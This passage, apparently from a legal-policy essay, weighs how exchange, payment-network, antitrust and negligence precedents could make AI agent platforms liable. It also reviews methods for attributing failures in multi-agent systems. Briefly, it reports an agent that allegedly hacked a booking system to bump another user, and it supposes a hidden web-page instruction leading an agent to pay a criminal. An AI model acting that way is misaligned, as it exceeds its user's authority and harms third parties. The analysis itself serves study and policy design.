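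Zhang and Xu give a more direct answer. They propose that a platform should have to admit agents that meet verifiable requirements, which they call certified delegation. It rests on a "delegation right", which lets account holders authorise an automated proxy to do what they may already do by hand. Account holders must be able to withdraw permission at any time, and the agent can't exceed their own privileges. The right doesn't permit an agent to collect data in bulk, defeat tests designed to keep out bots or bypass payment security.

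A certified agent would have to limit how often it contacts the platform and collect no more data than it needs. The platform could not refuse it merely because it was automated. Under this scheme, Perplexity could hardly have kept its agent unlabelled, and Amazon could not have banned it outright.

Zhang and Xu think the right rule depends on the platform. In their model, users should have more control where their own effort and the agent's abilities create most of the value, and the platform should have more where the main concerns are identity, privacy or harm to third parties. This would probably give a shopping agent on Amazon more freedom than an agent that reads friends' messages on a social network.

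The proposal doesn't cover every agent platform, because the agent's right comes from a user who already has an account. A builder who wants to sell an agent's services on OKX would have no such right and would need some other protection against unfair exclusion. It would also be better for a regulator or an independent body to write the standard than a platform operator such as Amazon, which could design requirements that its own agents met easily and competitors' agents did not.

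Certification also tests agents individually, but agents that all pass can still cause harm when they interact. A hundred certified shopping agents might react to the same discount at once and empty a small shop's stock. The operator would need to keep the power to slow or pause all agents in such cases, and these limits should apply to its own agents too.

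## Precedents from exchanges, payment networks and pricing software

Stock exchanges have let strangers' software trade at high speed for decades, and card networks have long divided losses between companies that never deal with each other directly. So lawmakers and courts have already had to decide what the writer of a market's rules owes the people who follow them. They imposed most of these duties after a specific failure, so we can check whether the duties addressed its cause.

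### Exchanges that regulate their members

A US stock exchange is a company that also regulates its members, the brokers who trade there. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires exchanges to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Lawyers call this self-regulation, although exchanges have less freedom than the name suggests. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* requires an exchange to file each proposed rule change with the SEC and explain its purpose. The SEC publishes the proposal, invites comments and normally has 45 days to approve it or begin proceedings on whether to reject it. If the SEC misses its deadlines, the change counts as approved. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also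 rewrite an exchange's rules itself.

An exchange must obey its own rules and, unless it has a reasonable excuse, enforce them against its members. If it doesn't, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities or revoke its registration. By contrast, an agent marketplace that bans deceptive agents in its terms but never looks for them might face no penalty.

The same statute protects traders whom an exchange shuts out. The exchange must report the exclusion to the SEC, and the excluded party has 30 days to ask for a review. The SEC must overturn the decision if the stated grounds are untrue or if the exclusion burdens competition without good reason. Perplexity had no such body to appeal to when Amazon barred its shopping agent, so the two companies argued about an anti-hacking law instead.

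Advance filing has worked less well at getting exchanges to describe their software accurately. In 2015, the SEC penalised an exchange because some of its order types (preset instructions for handling a trade) worked differently from the descriptions it had filed. The exchange had told only certain high-speed trading firms how one of these order types actually worked. Agent platforms would be even more prone to this problem because many of their interaction rules are settings in code. A 45-day wait would also delay urgent fixes to a platform that changes its settings every week.

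### The Flash Crash, step by step

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, then regained much of the loss within minutes. The CFTC and the SEC investigated together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their findings. Their account begins with a mutual fund company that decided to sell E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against falling share prices.

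| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 p.m. | High-speed traders, who had been buying, begin to sell as well |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders exchange over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds, after a fall of over 5% in less than five minutes |
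| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the futures price soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in individual securities take place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When high-speed traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

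The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their software to stop when prices moved too far. As these firms withdrew, the only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders as low as one cent. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

This was largely an interaction harm, since the selling program and the firms' automatic stops all worked as designed. Misconduct probably also played a part. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to charges that included placing orders he intended to cancel, and US authorities said his orders had contributed to the imbalance that day. Economists still disagree about how much his orders mattered, even though investigators had far better records than most agent platforms keep.

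The five-second pause is the most useful part of this episode for platform operators. Futures recovered after it, while many shares kept falling without an equivalent pause across all exchanges. This suggests that the pause helped but does not prove it, because the two markets differed in other ways and the comparison rests on one afternoon.

*Virtual Agent Economies* treats the 2010 crash as a warning that problems in an agent market could spread to the human economy. It also predicts "high-frequency negotiation", in which people's assistants bargain with each other faster than anyone can follow. Feedback like that of 2010 could then occur in a market that doesn't trade shares or futures. For example, agents might repeatedly subcontract the same job to one another, and other agents might mistake the activity for strong demand.

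### Trading pauses and their side effects

US exchanges responded with a rule called limit up-limit down, which began as a trial in April 2013. It gives each share a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

For most large companies' shares the percentage is 5%, so a share with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), if the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit or the best bid rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders there. If they don't, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

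A separate set of circuit breakers covers the whole market. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020), a fall of 7% or 13% normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% breaker went off four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

The evidence for the price bands is fairly good. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), which made the bands permanent, cites research by its own economists that found extreme, short-lived volatility was lower than under the earlier rules. More than 90% of the episodes in which a price touched its limit ended within five seconds. One study found more pauses and cancelled trades among smaller companies' shares, but it covered a period when the system sometimes calculated reference prices badly. In 2025, prices touched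 their limits 97,195 times and trading paused 10,763 times, and the committee that runs the system saw no need to adjust the bands.

Exchanges took years to coordinate how trading restarts after a pause. On August 24, 2015, a sharp fall at the opening triggered well over a thousand trading pauses, and many securities reopened at poor prices and then paused again. The exchanges later agreed that trading in a paused security could not restart anywhere until its main exchange had held an auction to find a sensible price.

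A safety rule can also fail because of the software that implements it. In June 2024, the price of Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares appeared to drop from over $620,000 to $185. Pringle (2024) reports in *Traders who scooped up Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway shares* that the body supplying market data blamed a problem with price bands, possibly due to a software update. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) cancelled all trades at or below $603,718.30 and allowed no appeal.

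China had a worse experience with the market-wide circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped. The breaker ended trading early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it.

Setting a limit therefore involves a trade-off, as the SEC's order explains. Wide bands let bad trades through, while narrow bands interrupt honest ones and make it harder to discover what a share is worth. When the exchanges proposed narrowing the bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, judging by past data, ordinary shares could hit their limits four times as often. The exchanges thought this wouldn't happen because traders would adjust their quotes to the narrower bands. The SEC did not decide whether they were right, but approved the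 change because it would prevent more trades at mistaken prices. The exchanges agreed to analyse the results in a later report.

Regulators are already considering the same tools for agents. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks human approval is unrealistic at the speed of agent trading. She is looking at kill switches and circuit breakers instead. These tools should suit an agent marketplace that sells something uniform, such as an hour of computing time. A price band would be of little use for a custom research report, which has no recent price to base the band on. Even for computing time, agents might just move to a competitor if only one marketplace paused trading, whereas a US trading pause applies on every exchange.

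### Knight Capital and the broker's share of responsibility

Exchanges are not responsible for preventing every trading accident. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had updated its software to take part in a new NYSE program for small investors' orders, which launched on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

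Knight's order system ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once activated the old function, so customers' orders now activated it on that server. The function was supposed to stop once an order was complete, but Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares in 2005 and never retested the function.

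The server therefore kept sending orders, and in 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. One of Knight's accounts had a $2 million limit, which no software enforced.

The SEC pursued Knight, not the NYSE, even though the exchange's new program had prompted Knight's software update. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

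This division of duties is sensible because each party was best placed to stop a different part of the problem. Knight could compare the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it. The exchange received only valid orders from a member in good standing, but it could see what those orders did to the market as a whole. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading while the price moved by over 10%.

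Most agent platforms have no broker between the platform operator and the people who build agents. On a marketplace like OKX's, either the operator or the builder therefore checks spending limits, and the builder may be one person with little money. In a company workflow, a single firm would be both operator and builder.

Brokers keep their duties when AI agents trade shares. Robinhood, a US broker, opened accounts for customers' AI agents in July 2026. It lets customers limit an agent's funds and disconnect it, but told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for what their agents do. That may settle whether Robinhood or the customer bears a trading loss, but it doesn't override the market access rule, which applies to whichever broker sends the order to an exchange, whether a person or a model chose the trade.

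### Duties to keep the market's machinery working

Exchanges' own systems also fail. In May 2012, a flaw in Nasdaq's software disrupted the first day of trading in Facebook's shares and left many investors unsure whether they had bought any. In August 2013, a failure in a shared data system stopped trading in all Nasdaq-listed stocks for about three hours. The SEC responded in 2014 with Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which covers exchanges, clearing houses, large private trading venues and the systems that distribute market data. The rule requires them to test their capacity and backup plans, notify the SEC promptly of significant failures, tell affected members and review their systems every year.

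It is hard to know how many failures the regulation has prevented, because nobody can observe the market without it. The Berkshire Hathaway incident shows that faulty updates still get through. However, the regulation has given the SEC rules it can enforce before investors lose money. In 2018, the NYSE and two affiliated exchanges agreed to pay $14 million over several violations, including inadequate backup arrangements at two of them.

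This regulation would be easier to apply to agent platforms than price bands, because it doesn't depend on what people are trading. Regular security testing could have found a weakness like Moltbook's exposed database. But the regulation relies on an organisation having engineers, auditors and a regulator to notify, and a small platform operator may have none of them.

The European Union's equivalent goes further into how participants' software behaves. MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. Article 48 requires an exchange to:

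- make members test their algorithms, and provide a place to do it
- reject orders that exceed preset volume or price limits, or are clearly mistaken
- halt or restrict trading briefly after a large, sudden price movement
- limit how many orders members place without completing a trade
- be able to identify orders that an algorithm generated, and which algorithm it was

Article 17 puts matching duties on the trading firms, which must have their own limits and be able to shut their algorithms down.

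The AI Act might leave a platform operator without duties if its rules contain no AI, but Article 48 of MiFID II applies to an exchange however it writes its rules. A lawyer Adoni interviewed notes that the AI Act doesn't class AI-based trading as high-risk, so MiFID II matters more for agents that trade shares.

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London mistakenly created a $444 billion basket of shares to sell. According to Pringle, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and $1.4 billion had been sold across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest. The exchanges' limits did not prevent a damaging fall in Swedish share prices, which briefly dropped by about 8%. European exchanges set their own thresholds for halts, while US exchanges share one set of bands.

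Testing is the hardest of these duties to transfer to agent platforms. A conventional trading algorithm is predictable enough that a test shows roughly what it will do in similar conditions. An agent running on a language model may act differently after the developer updates the model or another agent sends it an unusual message. A platform operator could still offer a test environment, but a pass would be weaker evidence of later behavior than it is on an exchange.

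### When investors can't sue an exchange

US exchanges have heavy regulatory duties but unusual protection from liability. Courts give them absolute immunity from private lawsuits over their regulatory work because they are using powers the government delegated to them. The Second Circuit's *City of Providence v. Bats Global Markets* (2017) lists six protected activities, including disciplining members, enforcing securities rules and publicly announcing trade cancellations.

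The immunity does not cover an exchange's commercial activities. In *City of Providence*, investors alleged that exchanges had sold high-speed traders faster data, special order types and space for servers next to the exchanges' own, without fully disclosing the effects on everyone else. The exchanges argued that the SEC had approved such products. The court held that selling them was not regulation and let the case go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

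| Complaint against the exchange | Immune? |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq mishandled its announcement that it would cancel trades (2005) | Yes |
| The NYSE failed to police firms on its trading floor (2007) | Yes |
| Nasdaq advertised a company that turned out to be a fraud (2007) | No |
| Nasdaq should have halted trading in Facebook's shares (2013) | Yes |
| Nasdaq designed and tested its software for Facebook's first day badly (2013) | No |
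| Exchanges sold products that favoured high-speed traders (2017) | No |

Foley & Lardner's *Stock Exchange Immunity Erodes As Biz Models Evolve* (2018) describes courts as increasingly unwilling to treat an exchange's commercial activities as regulation. It traces the trend to the advertising case, *Weissman v. Nasdaq*. After the Facebook ruling, Nasdaq settled with investors for $26.5 million.

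The Facebook case is the most instructive for agent platforms because the judge treated Nasdaq's decision on the day differently from its earlier engineering. The judge protected the decision not to halt trading, which Nasdaq had to make quickly and in public view, but left Nasdaq open to claims over careless engineering done months earlier. Courts could reasonably draw the same distinction between a platform operator's hurried decision about a suspicious agent and its failure to build a spending limit.

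Agent platforms have no claim to the full immunity, since no government has delegated power to them. Lawmakers who required platform operators to exclude dangerous agents might want to grant it so that excluded builders couldn't sue. But the US version is broad enough that it protected the NYSE even against claims that it had knowingly let its members break the rules. The SEC can still punish an exchange when private lawsuits are impossible. Without such a regulator, immunity would leave nobody able to hold a negligent platform operator responsible.

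### How card networks divide fraud losses

Visa and Mastercard connect banks that issue cards with banks that serve merchants. They set rules for everyone involved, but they rarely cover the loss when a thief uses a card.

US law limits how much customers can lose to payment fraud. In 1970, after banks mailed out millions of credit cards that nobody had requested, Congress limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. For debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a 1978 law sets the limit at $50 if the customer reports a lost card within two business days and $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report fraudulent transfers within 60 days of receiving the bank statement that shows them can lose everything taken later.

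The networks' private rules then divide what remains between the banks, and the merchant's bank usually passes its share on to the merchant.

| Loss | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|
| Counterfeit card used in a US shop | Whichever side, issuing bank or merchant, hasn't adopted chip technology |
| Stolen card number used online | The merchant |
| The same, after the bank has verified the buyer | The issuing bank |
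| Customer tricked into sending a bank transfer, US | The customer |
| Customer tricked into sending a bank transfer, UK | The sending and receiving payment firms, half each, up to £85,000 |

The first row dates from October 2015. Until then, the issuing bank usually paid for counterfeit cards used in shops, so US merchants had little reason to buy chip readers. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants who had switched to chip readers fell by more than three-quarters by the end of 2018. But criminals moved online, where chips don't help, and total losses from card fraud kept rising. Even so, the 2015 change is a good example of a private rule-writer using liability to get a precaution adopted, broadly in line with the cheapest-cost-avoider theory.

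It also shows the danger of letting a network allocate losses as it likes. Merchants complained that they had bought chip readers, then waited months for certification while paying for fraud. They sued the networks for conspiring to shift the costs onto them, and Visa and Mastercard eventually agreed to pay almost $200 million. A network earns fees from both banks and merchants but has less reason to be fair to whichever group can't easily leave.

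Since October 2024, a British regulator has required payment firms to reimburse most victims of bank transfer fraud. Bank transfers have no chargebacks, the card networks' procedure for reversing a payment, and a voluntary code had left many victims without compensation. The important innovation was making the receiving firm pay half, because that firm opened the fraudster's account and had previously had little to lose. An agent marketplace that admits a dishonest builder is in a similar position.

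### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Payment networks began adapting their systems to AI agents in 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April, give an approved agent a token that replaces the card number and can carry limits the cardholder sets. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October, lets merchants check a digital signature to tell an approved agent from a malicious bot. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September, stores the user's request in a signed "mandate" that a bank or merchant can examine later.

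These measures deal much more with proof than with who pays for losses. If a thief steals the token, the ordinary rules for unauthorised payments can apply. If an agent stays within its spending limit but books a flight to the wrong city, the signed record may show that the user authorised the agent, but not that anyone wanted that flight. At launch, the schemes relied mainly on existing dispute procedures, which the networks designed for human buyers.

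US consumer law may not help the traveller much. The rules for electronic transfers generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave whoever made it access to the account and hadn't told the bank to withdraw that access. Congress wrote that exception for people, such as a relative who borrows a debit card, but a bank could argue that it fits an agent too. The argument is weaker if a hidden instruction on a web page made the agent pay a criminal, because a third party has hijacked the customer's authority.

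Payment networks are nonetheless a better model for agent marketplaces than stock exchanges are. Visa standardises payments and the handling of disputes, so it doesn't need to know whether a merchant sells shoes or legal advice. A marketplace could similarly say in advance whether the buyer, the builder or the marketplace pays when an agent exceeds its authority. Cryptocurrency payments can't be reversed once complete, so the model works less well for them unless the marketplace first holds the money in escrow. The model also gives businesses less protection, because the law on electronic transfers covers only consumers' accounts.

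### When the pricing rule itself is the problem

Exchanges and card networks mostly answer for how they supervise others. In pricing software, authorities have gone after the company that designed the rule.

The simplest example is a Lithuanian case involving Eturas, which ran a booking system that many travel agencies shared. In 2009, Eturas sent the agencies a message about capping online discounts at 3%, then changed the software so that larger discounts required extra steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined both Eturas and the agencies. In 2016, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that, even without contact between them, agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined in unless they had objected, reported it or otherwise distanced themselves. A platform operator that capped discounts for all the AI agents on its marketplace would be doing much the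 same thing.

RealPage is a harder case because its software recommended rents but didn't impose them. Landlords supplied private lease data, and the software used data from competing landlords to suggest a rent for each apartment. After a ProPublica investigation in 2022, tenants filed class actions against RealPage and many of its customers. The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that the software helped landlords avoid competing on rent and made it harder to lower prices than to raise them. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its suggestions and often did.

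Estimates of the harm differ widely. White House economists estimated in 2024 that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of about $70 a month. In an academic study, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated the extra margin at about $25 and found that the software also helped landlords respond to changing demand. Because some of what the software did was useful, banning all pricing software would be a crude remedy.

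In a settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to change the rules its software uses to calculate rents. The software may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate a rent, and any such data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old. RealPage must remove or redesign the features that discouraged price cuts, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies. The company paid no fine to the department and admitted no wrongdoing. Separately, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay tenants over $141 million.

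The result is close to what supporters of platform responsibility want, since the authorities reached the one party that could change the formula for every landlord at once. But competition law doesn't prohibit every shared tool. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, because the hotels had not agreed among themselves to follow it and the plaintiffs did not allege that it pooled the hotels' confidential data.

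California has since made such cases easier to bring with AB 325, a law on common pricing algorithms that took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, as well as coercing someone into adopting its recommendations. It applies to the software's supplier as well, because it covers distribution. Plaintiffs also no longer need to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. In 2025, New York more narrowly restricted algorithms that coordinate rents between landlords.

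AB 325 could reach agent marketplaces without amendment. A platform operator that suggests prices to sellers' agents based on competitors' prices is probably distributing a common pricing algorithm. If the operator also ranks agents lower for ignoring its suggestions, a court might call that coercion. The law might even cover a model shared by many sellers' agents if the model uses competitors' prices to recommend what each seller should charge, although a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

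Agents that reach the same high price by reading a public list, as in Anthropic's experiment, would probably escape liability. Competition law has long been hard to apply to companies that match each other's prices without agreeing to, and AB 325 doesn't forbid such matching. The platform operator might not be liable either if it only published the list.

### What agent platforms lack

Exchange regulation depends on conditions that agent platforms often can't meet. An exchange deals with licensed brokers who have capital, compliance staff and a reputation to protect. An agent on an open network may have an owner nobody can identify, and if the platform bans the agent, a copy can return under another name. Fines and suspensions therefore deter such an owner far less than they deter a broker.

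Exchanges also trade standard products. One share in a company is the same as another of its class, so software can detect when a price has moved too far, and an exchange can cancel a trade by returning the shares and the money. A marketplace can refund the fee for a negotiation that went badly, but it can't make the other party forget what the agent revealed.

The SEC supervises every US stock exchange, which is why they all use the same trading pauses. But an agent marketplace for legal research, advertising and cryptocurrency could fall under several regulators, or none with a clear mandate. Its users and servers might also be in different countries.

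These differences are partly a result of regulation, so they aren't only a reason to avoid it. Brokers have capital and compliance staff because the law requires them to. Exchanges wrote standard terms long before the SEC existed, and an agent marketplace can likewise require verified owners, deposits and fixed contract terms. OKX already reviews agents before admitting them and holds money for complex work in escrow, so it has some of what exchange-style duties would need, while Moltbook has very little.

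Competition law requires none of these conditions. Authorities could pursue RealPage without first licensing landlords or creating a regulator for rental software, and they could pursue the operator of an agent marketplace in the same way if it wrote a rule that stopped agents from competing. But competition law only addresses harm to competition, so it would not help if a hundred agents exhausted a shared service in a marketplace where prices were competitive.

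## Proving a platform operator liable

Stock exchanges and card networks work under statutes and contracts that settle many disputes in advance, but someone who loses money because of how agents interact on an ordinary marketplace will usually have to prove the platform operator was negligent. This means showing that the operator owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a loss the law compensates. The hypothetical claim below illustrates these requirements under California law, because California has a statute on blaming AI for harm and its courts have decided several relevant cases.

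### A loss without a faulty agent

A marketplace sells computing time at a price that changes with every bid. One evening, a film studio's agent and a drug company's agent both need a lot of it before morning. A third agent, a reseller's, buys whenever the price climbs quickly. Each bid gives the other agents a reason to bid more, and the hourly price of a machine rises from $4 to an average of $40 over the next hour.

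A weather-forecasting company has never used the marketplace, but it rents machines from a supplier under a contract that ties its price to the marketplace's published price. It runs 2,000 machines during that hour and is billed $80,000 instead of $8,000. It wants the extra $72,000 back.

Victims of other incidents have had more obvious wrongdoing to point to. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian whose agent, asked to get him into a sold-out fitness class, allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. In the forecaster's case, every bid was within the limits that the agent's owner had set. The forecaster could still sue the owners, but the platform operator is a better target because it let the price rise tenfold without a pause.

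### Did the operator owe the forecaster a duty?

People generally have no duty to control what others do. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court confirmed that someone who didn't create a risk usually has no duty to protect others from it, unless a special relationship exists. The forecaster should therefore base the claim on the bidding rule, which the operator wrote, rather than on a failure to restrain three agents. That would also help against a Section 230 defence, since the claim would concern the marketplace's design rather than anything users had posted.

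A bigger obstacle is that the forecaster lost only money. US courts usually don't let strangers recover financial losses caused by negligence when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. In 2015, a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019, partly because it saw no sensible limit to such liability. The operator could make the same argument, because a spike in a widely used price could affect thousands of contracts.

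California makes an exception when the defendant's work was closely connected to a particular claimant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the court let a restaurant sue a contractor whose delays in renovating its premises had cost it business, even though the building's owner had hired the contractor. The forecaster would have a similar argument if the marketplace had sold its price data to the supplier specifically for use in customers' contracts. If the marketplace had only displayed the price on a public web page, the claim would probably fail at this point.

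Many interaction harms are purely financial, so this rule could protect platform operators more than any uncertainty about AI does. The rest of the example assumes that the operator did sell its price data for this purpose and that the court finds a duty.

### Breach and the safer rule

The forecaster must prove which bidding rule was in force that evening, that the operator could have changed it, and that a reasonable operator would have. Even proving which rule was in force may require a dated record, because platforms can change their settings often.

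The obvious alternative is a short pause, like the ones on stock exchanges. Suppose the forecaster proposes that trading should stop for five minutes whenever the price more than doubles within a minute. To decide whether it was careless to do without this rule, a court could use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, which finds carelessness when

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the pause would cost $100,000 a year, including the cost of delaying honest trades, and would prevent $150,000 of harm each time the price spiked. If the operator should have expected two spikes a year, it was careless to leave out the pause, which would have prevented $300,000 of harm a year. If it should have expected one spike every ten years, leaving out the pause was reasonable, because the pause would have prevented only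 $15,000 of harm a year on average. The claim could therefore depend on how often prices had spiked before, and the operator holds the price records.

Mukherjee and Chang show how a claimant can use a defendant's own records and its competitors' designs. In their example, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023 because its software made it pull over after a collision. Waymo and Mobileye had published safety plans under which their cars would stop instead, which is good evidence that a safer design was feasible. The forecaster could likewise point to marketplaces that already pause trading.

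An operator could still be liable for not using pauses even if no other agent marketplace uses them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them at the time. He reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

The forecaster is unlikely to avoid these arguments by claiming strict liability. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful probably won't impose it on AI makers under current law. Another law professor, Anat Lior, pointed out that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, for example when a self-driving car runs a red light. But prices can spike even when nobody has been careless, so the forecaster will probably need direct evidence about the rule.

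### Is allowing unmoderated interaction a design choice?

Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, Operational Agency, includes a diagram for organising the evidence, as well as the stand-ins for intent, foresight and care described earlier. The diagram shows people, companies and AI agents as points, and the influence of one on another as arrows. A court would label each arrow, for example as an instruction or a design choice, and judge its legal weight as heavy, moderate or light.

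In one example, a research agent's subagents copy copyrighted material. The developer could bear heavy responsibility if its own tests had shown that the system favoured infringing sources and it had relied on an easily evaded blocklist. A user who innocently asked for a market report would bear little responsibility.

The main version of the diagram does not include a platform operator. Near the end of the article, Mukherjee and Chang suggest adding one for sites such as Moltbook, where an agent might absorb a harmful strategy from thousands of other agents and no single owner's choices would explain what it did. They argue that the operator's choice to permit unrestricted, unmoderated interaction is a decision about safety design, and that courts should judge it by the same standard of care as a developer's choice to leave out content filters.

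This would help the forecaster because it treats the absence of a rule as the operator's choice. But "unmoderated" is too vague to win the case. A moderator who read every bid that evening would have approved them all, because the problem was how the bids affected each other. The forecaster still has to name the missing rule and show it was worth having.

The proposal also deals only with fault. Mukherjee and Chang leave factual causation and damages to ordinary law, and they would not find an operator at fault if neither a reasonable inquiry nor the system's own warnings would have revealed the risk. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a marketplace operator would struggle to argue that automated bidding spirals were unforeseeable, but that argument might succeed for a newer kind of harm caused by interactions between agents.

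### Proving that the rule caused the loss

To prove causation, the forecaster must normally show that it would have avoided the loss if the operator had taken reasonable care. Because the market is software, experts could test this by rerunning the evening many times and changing one thing at a time, which is impossible in most accident cases. The table gives invented results for such a test.

| Version of the evening | Average price per machine-hour | Forecaster's extra cost |
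|---|---|---|
| As it happened | $40 | $72,000 |
| Without the film studio's agent | $38 | $68,000 |
| Without the drug company's agent | $37 | $66,000 |
| Without the reseller's agent | $36 | $64,000 |
| With all three agents and a five-minute pause | $10 | $12,000 |

Removing any one agent makes little difference because the other two still outbid each other. Adding the pause cuts the extra cost by $60,000. If a court accepted these results, the forecaster would have shown that the lack of a pause caused $60,000 of its loss, far more than any single agent's presence did. It could not recover the remaining $12,000 from the operator, because the price would have risen somewhat even with the pause.

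The operator would challenge the test. The experts need the same models, instructions and stored memories that the agents had that evening, and these belong to several companies. A model developer may have withdrawn the version that one of the agents used. Agents don't behave exactly the same way each time, so the experts should report a range of results. And agents that know about a pause might bid differently, just as US exchanges expected traders to adjust to narrower price bands. But the forecaster only has to persuade the court that its account is more likely than not.

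Data from the real marketplace would be more convincing, such as results from a pause the operator had already tried on some trades. If the operator introduces the pause only after the spike, US courts generally won't accept that change as proof of negligence, because doing so could discourage companies from fixing problems. The forecaster could still use the change to show that a pause was feasible, if the operator denied that it was.

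### Can anyone trace the failure to one agent?

The operator could instead blame the spike on one of the agents and argue that the agent's owner should pay. Some AI tools read the records of a failed task to identify the agent and the step responsible, but in the 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the AI usually picked the wrong step.

Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first maps how each step used information from earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards. In one case, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table, but a second misread it and left out a film, so a later step reported five films instead of six. The method correctly traced the error to the second agent's misreading rather than to the final answer.

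Finding the cause of a failure may depend as much on the records as on the method used to analyze them. Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' collection of 184 failures, contains what the agents produced but not the instructions and messages they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of those cases, nobody could reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. It presents 220 other failures with full records and the software needed to rerun them.

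| Records and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Planted errors, Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' failures, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The same failures, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same failures, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The figures for Deng and colleagues come from the best of the three models they tested. Without their method, when the same model read each Who&When record all at once, it identified the correct agent only 62.5% of the time and the correct step only 17.9% of the time, so most of the improvement in finding the step came from the method.

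The results on planted errors are the least relevant to a lawsuit, because the error in a real dispute isn't known beforehand. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the makers of the planted-error collection took successful runs, inserted one known error into each and kept those that then failed. On Who&When, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was markedly worse at identifying which step was at fault than at identifying which agent was.

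Human experts disagree too. Before they discussed the uncertain cases, the experts who labelled failures for Chen and colleagues scored 0.72 for agreement on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts for opposing sides in court would have less reason to settle their differences. US federal judges also consider a method's error rate before they let an expert rely on it, so an expert would have trouble getting a judge to accept a method that picks the wrong step almost half the time.

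These methods assume that somebody made a decisive mistake, so even better accuracy wouldn't solve the forecaster's problem. Deng and colleagues define a decisive mistake as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the task succeed. Their tool labels one step as the decisive mistake in every failure it examines, so it might choose a bid by the reseller's agent that was entirely proper.

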